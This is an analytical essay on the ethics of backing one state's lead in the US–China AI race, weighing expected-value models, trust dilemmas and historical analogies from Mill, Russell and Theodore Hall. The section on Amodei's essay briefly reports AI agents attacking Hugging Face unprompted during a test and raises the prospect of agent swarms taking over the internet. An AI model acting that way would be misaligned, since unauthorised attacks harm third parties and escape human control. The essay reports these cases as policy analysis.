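Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the risk depends on how developers train and test their models and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He objects to treating it as a fixed probability, like a roll of the dice. The test can account for this by letting r vary. If developers reduced r from 10% to 8% while p stayed at 0.70, the expected value would rise by 1.42, from 63.9 to 65.32. That is more than two and a half times the gain from raising p by two points.

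### An agreement in place of a winner

So far, either A or B leads. They might instead agree to slow down together, or to share control of the most capable systems. Suppose such an agreement would be worth 75, a little less than A's lead because A would have to compromise with B. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe would be only 3%, because neither state would be in a hurry. The agreement is then worth 0.97 × 75 = 72.75, compared with 63.9 for the contest. If there is a 20% chance of agreement, the expected value overall is

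0.2 × 72.75 + 0.8 × 63.9 = 65.67.

Now add the policy that raises A's chance of winning the contest to 72%. This makes the contest worth 64.44. But suppose B responds by walking out of the talks, and the chance of agreement falls to 10%. The expected value is now

0.1 × 72.75 + 0.9 × 64.44 = 65.27.

The policy has made things worse, even though A is much better than B and the contest is no more dangerous than before. With these numbers, the policy improves the expected outcome only if it reduces the chance of agreement by less than about five percentage points.

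Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September essay suggests that this could happen. The essay called for slowing down, but it also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the Chinese government's response two days later. Liu wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb first, and commenters on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him. According to the ChinaTalk article about him, Chinese AI researchers are starting to conclude that only anti-Chinese ideology motivates their American counterparts. Any agreement would need researchers like these to help check that both countries complied.

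Beijing might still have refused to slow down if Amodei had left out the chips. A larger American lead might even make agreement more likely, as Anthropic argues. Amadori and colleagues quote a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should offer China a deal once it is clear that China will lose. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its own AI.

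China might well be more willing to sign an agreement in that position, but a United States that was sure of winning would have less reason to offer good terms. China would also have less reason to trust the United States to keep them. So the best time to negotiate may be when each state thinks it could lose.

### Why racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons people give for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They assume, as they think any case for racing must, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

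If China also understands what superintelligence would do, it will see an American project as a threat to its existence and may attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. It might use cyber or conventional weapons and gamble that the United States would not respond with nuclear ones. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't grasp the stakes, didn't know how close the project was to completion, or expected to win the race itself. If China didn't grasp the stakes, it wouldn't be racing, so the United States wouldn't need to race either. Secrecy is unlikely because the project would need enormous data centres. And if China expected to win, the race would be too close for anyone to pause for testing.

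*Please don't win the AI race* asks American readers to imagine the same situation with China ahead. Readers who would then want their own government to sabotage the Chinese project can hardly expect Beijing to be more patient. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. He adds that an overwhelming lead could look to China like "a closing window".

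The assumptions also make losing control of AI more dangerous. A system that could defeat every other country's armed forces could presumably defeat those of the country that built it. It would also have to improve extremely fast to keep rivals from catching up, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.

Finally, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, so Congress and the courts could not restrain them. Katzke and Futerman conclude that winning the race would probably destroy the liberal democracy that racers want to protect. Racing could therefore make premise 3 of the impartial argument false, because the winning state might no longer be the one the supporter judged to be benevolent.

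Katzke and Futerman think the race to advanced AI is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. Many people who accept that racing is dangerous still think it is unavoidable, because they see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (the paper's table seems to print these last two the wrong way round). If c is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10c on average and racing is worth 2c + (1 − c), so a state should hold back if c is more than one in nine. Inspectors wouldn't have to be very reliable to give it that much confidence.

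The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. In the example, a state that holds back while its rival races does only slightly worse than if both had raced. But if the winner gains a decisive advantage, the state that held back would be at its rival's mercy. If we lower its payoff in that case from 0 to −20, a state should hold back only if c is more than about 72%. The states would still face a trust dilemma, but they would need much better inspections than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

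Equal concern makes restraint somewhat easier to justify. In another of their examples, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A state that regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But if China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, the risk of extinction is 10% if the United States builds superintelligence and 2% if it doesn't. A Kenyan who thinks life under Chinese dominance would be much better than extinction may well want the United States to wait.

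This may count less against modest support, such as keeping a few months ahead. Katzke and Futerman distinguish racing to superintelligence from preserving a general technological advantage, which they say need not involve a race. If AI improves gradually, other states can roughly keep up, nobody gets a decisive advantage and China has little reason to bomb data centres. Modest support is then fairly safe, but it also achieves less, because V(A) and V(B) are closer together. A supporter can't assume a decisive advantage when estimating the benefits of a lead and gradual progress when estimating the risks.

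Beijing may also find it hard to tell modest support from racing. Several companies already say they are trying to build superintelligence, and ordinary commercial models need very large data centres. Both facts count against Katzke and Futerman's view that a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary AI development because it would need the very largest data centres.

### Buying time for caution

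The main argument on the other side, made in Amodei's September essay, is that a secure lead makes caution possible. He says he became convinced that AI companies must slow down because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

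Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes that "even an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

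Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do regardless of what others decide. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Infobae reports that this agreement could include a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. Amodei compares such a limit to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and considers it barely possible.

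The lead matters most for the agreement among democracies. Amodei says that if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead, so he wants the lead to be "as large as possible". In the test, slowing down reduces r, and the lead keeps p from falling too far during the slowdown.

Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, proposes a similar plan in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. He argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists him among the people behind the 2022 chip controls, so he is partly defending his own policy. Aschenbrenner put forward the idea before either man, writing in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that every month of lead would matter for safety because the risks are greatest in a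 tight race.

A year or two is longer than the present lead, but the United States may be able to slow down for longer than its lead without falling behind. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies so closely. If those companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Parrack adds that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. It could then give up some of its lead to work on safety and regain it later. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of the safety rules proposed so far at perhaps 1 or 2%.

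Slowing down may also prevent setbacks. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. But he warns that the lead isn't real if China can steal the models, and American companies are not on course to protect them from a determined state. This is a reason for using the first part of any lead to improve security.

Amodei treats the size of the lead as a limit on how much democracies can slow down. An impartial person has no fixed limit and should accept some risk of China pulling ahead in return for a large enough improvement in safety. With V(A) at 80 and V(B) at 50, for example, reducing r from 10% to 8% is worth doing even if it lowers A's chance of leading from 72% to 67%. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical blog post, asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every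 country joined it. His fear that authoritarian states would reach advanced AI first does not apply to a pause that includes them.

The plan also assumes that the leading state will give up some of its lead to slow down. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead, and that he has said "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, thought the United States was six to nine months ahead and concluded that every month counts, so it should not stop. Buchanan would instead use those months to test models. Qian expects the anxiety about China to persist even if the gap grows, because much of it comes from mistaken beliefs about Chinese strengths. If so, "get ahead first" could remain an argument against slowing down however large the lead becomes.

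There is some evidence that a company will use part of a lead to slow down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports a training delay that Amodei disclosed that November. But one company's delay doesn't commit its competitors or the government to doing the same. If the United States gets further ahead and nobody slows down, r stays at 10% or rises, and the supporter gains at most the 0.54 from raising p.

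## Earlier arguments for backing one power for the good of all

People argued for backing one power for everyone's sake long before advanced AI. John Stuart Mill defended British rule in India as good for Indians. Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly to unite the world, while the physicist Theodore Hall secretly helped the Soviet Union end that monopoly. In 1996, William Kristol and Robert Kagan called for American dominance, arguing that it would benefit other countries as well as their own.

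### Mill on benevolent despotism

Mill was a utilitarian and a famous defender of free speech. He also worked for 35 years as an official of the East India Company, which governed much of India on Britain's behalf until 1858.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that society may interfere with people only to prevent harm to others, but he excludes children and peoples he calls barbarous from this rule. He thinks liberty helps people improve only once they can learn from free and equal discussion. Until then, he considers despotism legitimate if the ruler aims at their improvement and actually brings it about.

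Mill extended this idea to relations between states. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), his rule against intervening in other countries covers only an equal community of nations "like Christian Europe". In a passage later reprinted as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he says that barbarians have no rights as a nation, except a right to the treatment that will prepare them to become one as soon as possible. He thought a conqueror could still wrong them as individuals, because ordinary morality between individuals still applied.

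Mill made the fullest version of the argument in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He argued that foreign rule is as legitimate as any other government if it does the most to help the subject people advance. He thought a good local despot was a rare accident and didn't last, while a free and civilised country ought to be able to supply one good ruler after another, backed by irresistible force. In effect, he was claiming that British benevolence could last. He also thought Britain understood liberty better than any other power and had shown more conscience in dealing with foreigners. He called rulers who did not even aim at their subjects' good "selfish usurpers".

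He had little faith in British voters, though. In the same chapter, *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, he argued that the best security for good government is for rulers to answer to the people they govern, but that making them answer to anyone else is as likely to do harm as good. He expected the English public to interfere mainly to promote Christianity or to help English settlers, who had friends and newspapers at home. He thought even well-meaning people in London would hear from deposed princes and rich landlords rather than from the poor.

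Mill therefore proposed several safeguards. A permanent body of specialists, like the Company, would govern India, and ministers in London could only inspect its work and veto its decisions. Its officials would have no duties except to the people they governed, and little chance to profit from misrule. They would join young, after a competitive examination, and learn the work by starting in junior posts. The viceroy would come from outside the service, so that he had no friends in it to promote. Parliamentary debates would force officials to defend themselves in public, which Mill thought useful even if only one or two listeners understood the subject. Even with these safeguards, he thought that truly good government was impossible under foreign rule, and that one could only choose between imperfect arrangements.

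Parliament had already ended the East India Company's rule by the time Mill wrote, and he feared that Britain and India would both suffer for it. Parliament made this change without consulting Indians, so Mill's safeguards could protect Indians only for as long as Britain chose to keep them.

The main modern criticism is that Mill let the rulers decide who was fit for freedom. Uday Singh Mehta's *Liberalism and Empire* (1999) argues that liberals such as Mill treated unfamiliar societies as immature instead of trying to understand them on their own terms. Jennifer Pitts's *A Turn to Empire* (2005) criticises Mill's crude division of the world into civilised and barbarous peoples. Mill set no date for British rule in India to end and no procedure for Indians to show that they were ready, but he thought Britain ought to let Canadians and Australians leave if they deliberately wished to.

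Mill's argument against a shared parliament for Britain and its settler colonies provides a good test of his own position. He asks how an Englishman would like his future to depend on an assembly in which two-thirds of the members came from Canada, South Africa and Australia, and he assumes that any Englishman would object. Yet England would still have a third of the votes in that assembly, while Indians had none in the parliament that ruled them.

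British rule in India lasted until 1947. It brought railways and a common legal system, but famine killed more than five million people in 1876–78 and another two to three million in Bengal in 1943. These famines came after Parliament had abandoned Mill's safeguards, but the Company already controlled Bengal's revenues when a catastrophic famine struck there in 1769–70.

We can't know how India would have developed without the British. But it has had no famine on the earlier scale since independence, and it held a general election with universal suffrage in 1951–52, when fewer than one in five Indians could read. Mill would have denied the vote to the rest. It seems much more likely that he had underestimated Indians than that British rule had prepared them for democracy, since most of those voters had received almost none of the preparation he considered necessary.

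### Russell and the atomic monopoly

Russell, who had gone to prison in 1918 for his writing against the First World War, began *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945) three days after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. He most wanted an international authority with sole control of uranium and atomic weapons, but he expected both the United States and the Soviet Union to refuse. A "less Utopian and less desirable" possibility was for the United States to use its temporary superiority to make every country disarm, except itself and close allies that shared their military secrets. If this took "one or two wars", he thought they would be short and America would win. A new League of Nations under American leadership could then keep the peace. He feared that Washington had too much respect for international justice to follow this plan.

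Russell was a socialist who didn't especially admire the United States. His main concern was that a war with atomic bombs on both sides would destroy civilisation. Only the Americans had the bomb then, and he thought Stalin's Russia had taken over the role of Nazi Germany.

That October, Russell set out the conditions under which a group of states could justifiably go to war to create a world government (Perkins, 1994, *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*). Some state must have refused to join and be impossible to persuade peacefully, the war must be winnable without exhausting the victors, the world government must be democratic, and the aim must be a system that makes war less likely. Russell wrote that if the Soviet Union still refused after time to think, all these conditions would be met, and a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find".

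Russell's article "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War" appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1946, after five American magazines had refused it, according to *Record Detail for 121383* in BRACERS, the catalogue of his correspondence. He had supported appeasing Hitler on pacifist grounds but now thought he had been wrong. He argued that giving way to each Soviet demand would encourage larger ones until one led to war. In December 1947 he told an audience in London that the West should form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join, and threaten it with war if it refused. He was inclined to think it would agree.

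He became more pessimistic in 1948, after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union kept rejecting the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He expected such a war to leave western Europe "lost to civilization" for centuries, but still thought it worth fighting. In November, answering a question at Westminster School, he said that if Soviet aggression continued, the West could fight before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, fight afterwards, or submit. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear.

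#### What he admitted, and how scholars read him

Newspapers reported that Russell had called for war, and he denied having urged an immediate attack. But in November 1950, according to Bone, an editor of Russell's papers, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his views on preventive war as incompatible with being its president. In 1951 Russell admitted having hoped that threats would make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille then published the letter. When a BBC interviewer asked in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, Russell replied that it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it. But he also said that he had forgotten ever holding the view, and in his autobiography he mentioned only the letter and the school talk, both from 1948.

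Perkins counts more than a dozen public statements that Russell made about Russia and war between 1945 and 1948. In Perkins's view, Russell publicly supported war only if the Soviet Union rejected an ultimatum, and until 1948 he expected the Soviets to accept one. The letter to Marseille is the one place where Russell clearly favours an ultimatum that he expects to fail. Perkins suspects that Russell's later accounts are muddled because he was embarrassed about this letter and had a poor memory.

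Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, thinks that Russell advocated a threat of war rather than war itself, and compares him to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a confession. The biographer Ronald Clark thought that Russell could disown preventive war only with "a considerable semantic wiggle". Lackey (1984), in *Russell's Contribution to the Study of Nuclear Weapons Policy*, notes that Russell's call in October 1945 came ten months before the event he later gave as his reason, the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan. Lackey also thinks that an ultimatum demanding a country's sovereignty hardly differs from a decision to attack it.

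Some of this dispute is about labels. In a reply to Blitz, Perkins says he doesn't mind whether we call the policy a form of preventive war, as long as we agree on what Russell proposed. On the evidence, Russell supported threatening an unprovoked attack, though he did not publicly call for one. In 1959 he accepted that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Anyone who makes such a threat has to count the risk of war against it.

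A simple calculation shows what the policy depended on. Suppose that a world government created peacefully is worth 100, one created by a short war 40, lasting coexistence between armed rivals 80, and an all-out nuclear war 0. Let q be the chance that the Soviet Union gives way to the threat, and w the chance that all-out nuclear war follows if nobody makes the threat. The threat is better if

100q + 40(1 − q) > 80(1 − w).

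If w is 20%, the threat is better only if q is above 40%. If w is above 50%, the threat is better even if the Soviet Union is certain to refuse. The values are invented, but they may explain how Russell could go from expecting the Soviet Union to give way to accepting a war without much change in his reasoning. He was so sure a worse war would come later otherwise that q hardly mattered.

#### Other options, and what happened

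Russell's contemporaries proposed less dangerous policies. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he would have founded it without the Soviet Union and let the Soviets join later. The American diplomat George Kennan recommended containing Soviet expansion patiently. He warned that threats could leave the Soviet government unable to back down, even if it wanted to. Blitz is sympathetic to Russell but considers it a weakness that Russell never answered Kennan.

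In an article of April 1948, Russell ranked the possible futures. He thought the best would be for America and the Soviet Union to divide the world and each leave the other's half alone, and the next best would be an early war that America won. He expected a war because he thought the Soviet Union was too insincere for a division to work.

The United States never issued the ultimatum, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The two powers then divided much of the world between them for 40 years, which was roughly the future that Russell had thought best but unlikely. His case for the threat required war to be very likely without it, and the evidence now counts against that. He could still have been right to fear a nuclear war, because the world came close to one in 1962 and may have avoided it by luck.

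He also misjudged the war he was willing to risk. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet army might well have overrun western Europe before those bombs could decide the war.

By the mid-1960s, the Vietnam War had led Russell to regard the United States as the main obstacle to world peace, though his ultimate aim had not changed. If Washington had taken his earlier advice, the state he now distrusted most would have been leading a world government for nearly 20 years, with no rival able to oppose it.

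### Theodore Hall and the case against a monopoly

Hall was one of the youngest physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In the autumn of 1944, aged 19, he went to New York on leave and offered his help to Soviet intelligence. Among other things, he passed on information about implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him, and most people learned of his role only after the US government released decoded Soviet cables in 1995.

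He explained his reasons two years later in a statement for *Bombshell*, Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel's book about him. He had feared what the United States might do with a monopoly on atomic weapons, especially if a depression followed the war as one had in the 1930s. He admitted that he had been wrong about the nature of the Soviet state and might have been wrong about what was necessary, but he was not ashamed of his younger self.

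Hall apparently shared Russell's concern for people everywhere and his belief that it mattered enormously who had the bomb, but they disagreed about whether one state could safely have it alone. Hall's argument depended on two states with the bomb restraining each other, not on the Soviet Union being better than the United States. His sympathy for the Soviet Union probably made it easier for him to believe in that restraint.

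Russell's articles suggest that Hall's fear was not absurd, since one of the world's most famous philosophers was urging Americans to use their monopoly much as Hall had feared, and for the good of humanity. Perkins also cites secret Pentagon plans from the late 1940s for surprise nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union. But armed forces plan for many wars they never fight, and President Truman did not use the bomb again while only the United States had it.

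The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but most of the credit goes to Klaus Fuchs, a more senior physicist at Los Alamos who gave the Soviets more detailed information. Hall, who doesn't seem to have known about Fuchs, may therefore have taken an enormous risk for a small effect, and this would have been so even if his judgement had been perfect.

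People still disagree about whether the effect was good. Nuclear deterrence may have kept the two powers from fighting each other, and an earlier Soviet bomb shortened the period in which Washington could have acted on advice like Russell's. But the bomb also made Stalin more secure. Within months of the first Soviet test, he approved North Korea's plan to invade the South, and the war killed more than two million people. Historians disagree about how much the bomb influenced his decision.

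Hall was also acting for millions of people who didn't know what he was doing and couldn't correct or reverse it. The government he was helping was one of the most repressive in the world. He may have prevented something worse, but that doesn't show that he had good enough evidence for his decision in 1944.

### Benevolent hegemony and public goods

After the collapse of the Soviet Union, no state could match the United States militarily. Kristol, a magazine editor, and Kagan, a historian, argued that it should preserve this advantage. In *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy* (1996), they called for "benevolent global hegemony", where hegemony means dominance strong enough to shape the rules other states live by. They wanted much higher military spending and more active promotion of democracy and free markets abroad. They wrote mainly for American conservatives, and many of their reasons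 concerned American interests, but they also claimed that other countries benefited from American power and that most major countries preferred it to the alternatives.

An existing theory in economics and political science supported part of this. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy by keeping its markets open to other countries' goods and lending to them in a crisis. Britain could no longer do this, and the United States was not yet willing.

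Later writers developed this idea into hegemonic stability theory, which treats open trade and security as public goods. It is hard to stop others from enjoying a public good once someone supplies it, so each state would rather let another pay. Suppose that policing the sea lanes costs 10 and is worth 30 to the world. A dominant state that receives 40% of the benefit gains 12, so it will pay the whole cost, but a state that receives 6% will not, because it gains only 1.8.

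This theory doesn't require the dominant state to be benevolent, because that state supplies the good for its own benefit. That makes the theory more robust than an argument from good character, but less useful to someone choosing between two states, since a dominant China would have the same incentive to keep the sea lanes open. The theory also covers only goods that the dominant state itself wants. Few people outside Rwanda would have gained much materially from stopping the genocide there in 1994, and the United States did not try, even though it was at the height of its power.

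The theory also predicts trouble when the leader declines. If its share of the benefit falls from 40% to 30%, policing the sea lanes is worth only 9 to it, so it stops. Robert Keohane, a political scientist, replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation can survive the leader's decline. Suppose two other states each receive 15% of the benefit, or 4.5. If the former leader pays 5 and the others pay 2.5 each, all three gain.

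Cooperation is difficult because each state would like the others to carry its share of the burden. Keohane argues that international institutions reduce this problem. They make it easier to see which states keep the rules, give states a reputation to protect, and save them from negotiating every agreement from scratch. States that deal with one another repeatedly can also withhold future cooperation from one that cheats. He accepts that American dominance helped to create many of these institutions after 1945, but he thinks maintaining an institution takes less power than founding one.

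The record since the 1970s mostly supports him. Governments agreed further tariff cuts even after the American share of the world economy had fallen far below its post-war peak, and in 1974 the main oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency to share oil in an emergency. But the United States remained the strongest country throughout, so this period tested cooperation under a declining leading power rather than without one. A harder test came in 2025, when the United States raised its tariffs to their highest level since the 1930s. Other countries continued to trade with one another largely on the old terms.

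The United States achieved much of the dominance Kristol and Kagan wanted for it, and some of the results were good for people far from America. Open markets helped hundreds of millions of people escape extreme poverty, many of them in China. American air power helped end the war in Bosnia. But both men had urged the removal of Saddam Hussein since the late 1990s, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq on the basis of false claims about its weapons. France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion but could not prevent it. Hundreds of thousands of people died in the war and the violence that followed.

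The invasion of Iraq is strong evidence against assuming that a democracy will use unmatched power well because its supporters have good intentions. A defender of American dominance could still call the invasion a mistake within a policy that did more good than harm, which may be true but is hard to measure.

### Which premises carried the weight

Mill's case depended mostly on premise 3, the claim that the favoured state would use its power better than the alternatives. He compared British rule with local despots and rival empires, and hardly considered that Indians might soon govern themselves well. He was right to doubt that a foreign government could know what its subjects needed, but this doubt did not change his conclusion.

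Russell relied much more on premise 4, which requires a policy to do more good than harm and to be better than any available alternative. He thought that coexistence would probably fail, so a short war looked acceptable by comparison. This premise failed, since Kennan's policy of containment was available and the two powers avoided war. Russell's later view of the United States also casts doubt on premise 3.

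The most important premise for Hall was premise 2, that it matters greatly to people everywhere which state leads. He thought it mattered so much that no state should hold the bomb alone. His most obvious mistake was about the Soviet Union, but premise 4 was probably the weakest part of his case, because Fuchs was already doing the same thing and the possible harm was immense.

Kristol and Kagan's argument, like Mill's, depends on premise 3, which the Iraq War badly weakened. Keohane's reply concerns premise 4. If institutions can supply most of the same public goods, the world has less need of a dominant state and less reason to accept its mistakes.

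These four cases can't show how often such arguments fail, because they are well known partly for being controversial, and two of them concern the same weapon in the same decade. Other cases make such arguments look better. Orwell's reluctant preference for America over Russia has held up fairly well. A West African in 1840 had good reason to want the Royal Navy to dominate the Atlantic, since it freed about 150,000 people from slave ships. But Britain also used its campaign against the slave trade to justify annexing Lagos in 1861. The failures count against the argument about AI only to the extent that it resembles them.

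## The objection that the argument proves too much

The case for a lead in AI relies on much the same reasoning that Mill used to defend British rule in India and Russell used to defend threatening the Soviet Union with war. Critics can therefore object that the argument proves too much, meaning that its reasoning would equally establish something plainly unacceptable. If equal concern for everyone could justify empire or preventive war, they can say, something must be wrong with how the argument uses it.

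### How the objection works

Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of someone who says that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove God's existence. A quick reply, which requires no opinion about God, is that nobody can disprove Bigfoot's existence either, so by the same reasoning you couldn't disbelieve in Bigfoot.

Readers of the post pointed out that the reply shows that the argument has a flaw but not where the flaw is, and that it relies on an analogy the other person can dispute. One reader imagines someone who condemns slavery because some masters beat their slaves. An opponent answers that some husbands beat their wives, so by that reasoning marriage must be wrong too. Another reader replies that a wife can leave a violent husband, whereas a slave can't leave his master, so the critic of slavery only needs to add that the victims can't get away.

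According to Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much*, people who say an argument proves too much may mean that one of its premises is false, that the premises give less than conclusive support, or that the conclusion doesn't follow from them at all. One of his examples is the monk Gaunilo's reply to Anselm, who had argued that God, as the greatest conceivable being, must exist because existing is greater than not existing. Gaunilo replied that a parallel argument would prove the existence of a perfect island.

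The five premises of the impartial argument lead fairly directly to the conclusion that anyone has reason to support state A, so a critic will usually have to fault a premise. Mizrahi reasons that if a parallel argument has the same valid form and a false conclusion, one of its premises must be false, and so one of the original premises must be false too. That last step doesn't follow. For example, all birds have feathers and a robin is a bird, so a robin has feathers. Replacing the robin with a bat gives a false conclusion, but only because a bat isn't a bird, which doesn't affect the argument about the robin.

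Similarly, Mill may have been wrong about India, but his error would be weak evidence about the United States and China. The objection is strong only if the premises are about as well supported in the unacceptable case as they are for AI.

### When both sides make the same argument

A Chinese software engineer whose village had no electricity when she was a child could make the same argument with China in place of A. She might add that the United States expanded across North America by driving out peoples with weaker technology, a worrying precedent for a country that may soon have the strongest technology in the world.

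A weak version of the symmetry objection is that the other side also believes its state is the more benevolent one. Nearly every defendant pleads not guilty, including the innocent ones, so a court gives the plea little weight and looks at the other evidence. A supporter should treat her own belief the same way. Suppose an American has a 90% chance of believing her country is the more benevolent one if it is, and an 85% chance if it isn't. If she started out 50% confident and learned only that she believes it, she should now be about 51% confident.

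The strong version claims that the Chinese engineer's evidence and judgement are as good as the American's. Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they are equally well placed to answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts as much as one's own. For example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. On this view, each should think the other is about as likely to be right as they are. One may discount the other's answer because she has drunk too much, but not because it is wrong, since that is what they disagree about. Similarly, if an American is 70% sure that an American lead would be better and a Chinese peer puts it at 30%, both should move to 50%.

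On the opposing steadfast view, a person can reasonably keep her belief when a peer disagrees. One defence is that some evidence is private. The American may have watched a court overrule a president, the engineer may remember the day the electricity came on, and neither can give the other her experience. But this defence is equally available to both of them. Also, if you trusted yourself whenever a peer disagreed, you could conclude after a hundred disagreements that you were much the better judge, although nobody had checked any of the answers.

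The equal weight view may itself prove too much. Many educated people defended slavery in 1850, and an abolitionist surely didn't have to give their opinion equal weight. A defender of the equal weight view can reply that slaveholders profited from slavery, which is an independent reason to discount their opinion. That seems right, but Americans also expect to profit from an American lead. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, points out that philosophers also disagree about how to respond to disagreement, so anyone whose policy is always to give ground will at some point have to give ground on that policy. He concludes that we should give ground on many matters, but not on how to respond to disagreement.

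It is hard to say whether the American and the engineer are peers. Friends who split bills can compare their past mistakes, but the American and the engineer disagree about the value of elections, the reliability of reports from Xinjiang and how much order matters compared with freedom. If they set all this aside, they have almost nothing by which to rate each other. The American might conclude that she needn't treat the engineer as a peer, but the engineer could conclude the same about her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that having no good reason to think either person is better placed to judge should affect us much as knowing they are equal would. It compares this to decisions that depend on people's weight, where it makes little difference whether two people weigh the same or we can't tell who is heavier.

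We do have some independent evidence, though. China's government blocks Wikipedia and censors discussion of the Tiananmen killings, so a typical Chinese citizen has probably seen less of the case against her government than a typical American has of the case against his. This is a reason to give the American's view somewhat more weight, especially about how the two governments treat their own people. But most Americans can't read Chinese and have never been to China. People who know both countries well and belong to neither might be the best judges, but they disagree too.

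An outsider can also notice a bias that insiders miss. Hoffman argues in *Should Effective Altruism be at war with North Korea?* that deliberation meant to be objective can adopt a framing that any reasonable third party would see as taking sides, and he gives the way people talk about nuclear disarmament as an example. "Keeping AI in responsible hands" may sound impartial in Washington, but people in Beijing are likely to hear it as keeping AI in American hands.

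One side can still be right about which state is better. But someone who began 90% sure of her answer might reasonably end up at about 65%, and this affects what she should do. The Stanford entry describes a doctor who can't tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. The doctor can suspend judgement, but if she continues the medication while she thinks, she has decided not to operate for now. Similarly, a government needs a policy on chip exports even if it is unsure which state would make better use of a lead.

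Suppose that an act would secure the lead for A, and that this would benefit people everywhere by 100 if the supporter is right about A and harm them by 100 if she is wrong. The expected benefit is 80 if she is 90% confident and 30 if she is 65% confident. A measure that harms everyone by 10 is worthwhile at either level. A campaign of sabotage that does 50 in harm is worthwhile only at 90%, and a war that does 90 isn't worthwhile at either. If disagreement lowers her confidence, she can therefore still support A in mild ways, but many drastic acts are no longer justified.

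### Conquest by the best state

If A would use power better than anyone else, one might ask why an impartial person should want it to have only a lead. If we replace "support A's lead" with "help A conquer B", the first three premises can stay almost unchanged, and the argument would then seem to justify conquest by whichever state is best.

One reply is that conquest uses far worse means than research grants and chip controls, because it kills people and the survivors often go on resisting for years. However, AI might weaken this reply. A state that could disable another country's army and power grid through cyber attacks might conquer it with very little bloodshed. Someone who objects to conquest only because of the killing would then have little reason to object.

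Consent is a more lasting difference. People in other countries haven't agreed to A's lead, but they keep their own governments and laws and can refuse to buy A's technology. People in a conquered country lose these choices. The last difference is that a lead is easier to reverse. A six-month lead disappears if the leader stops working, but conquest usually lasts until the conqueror leaves or is driven out.

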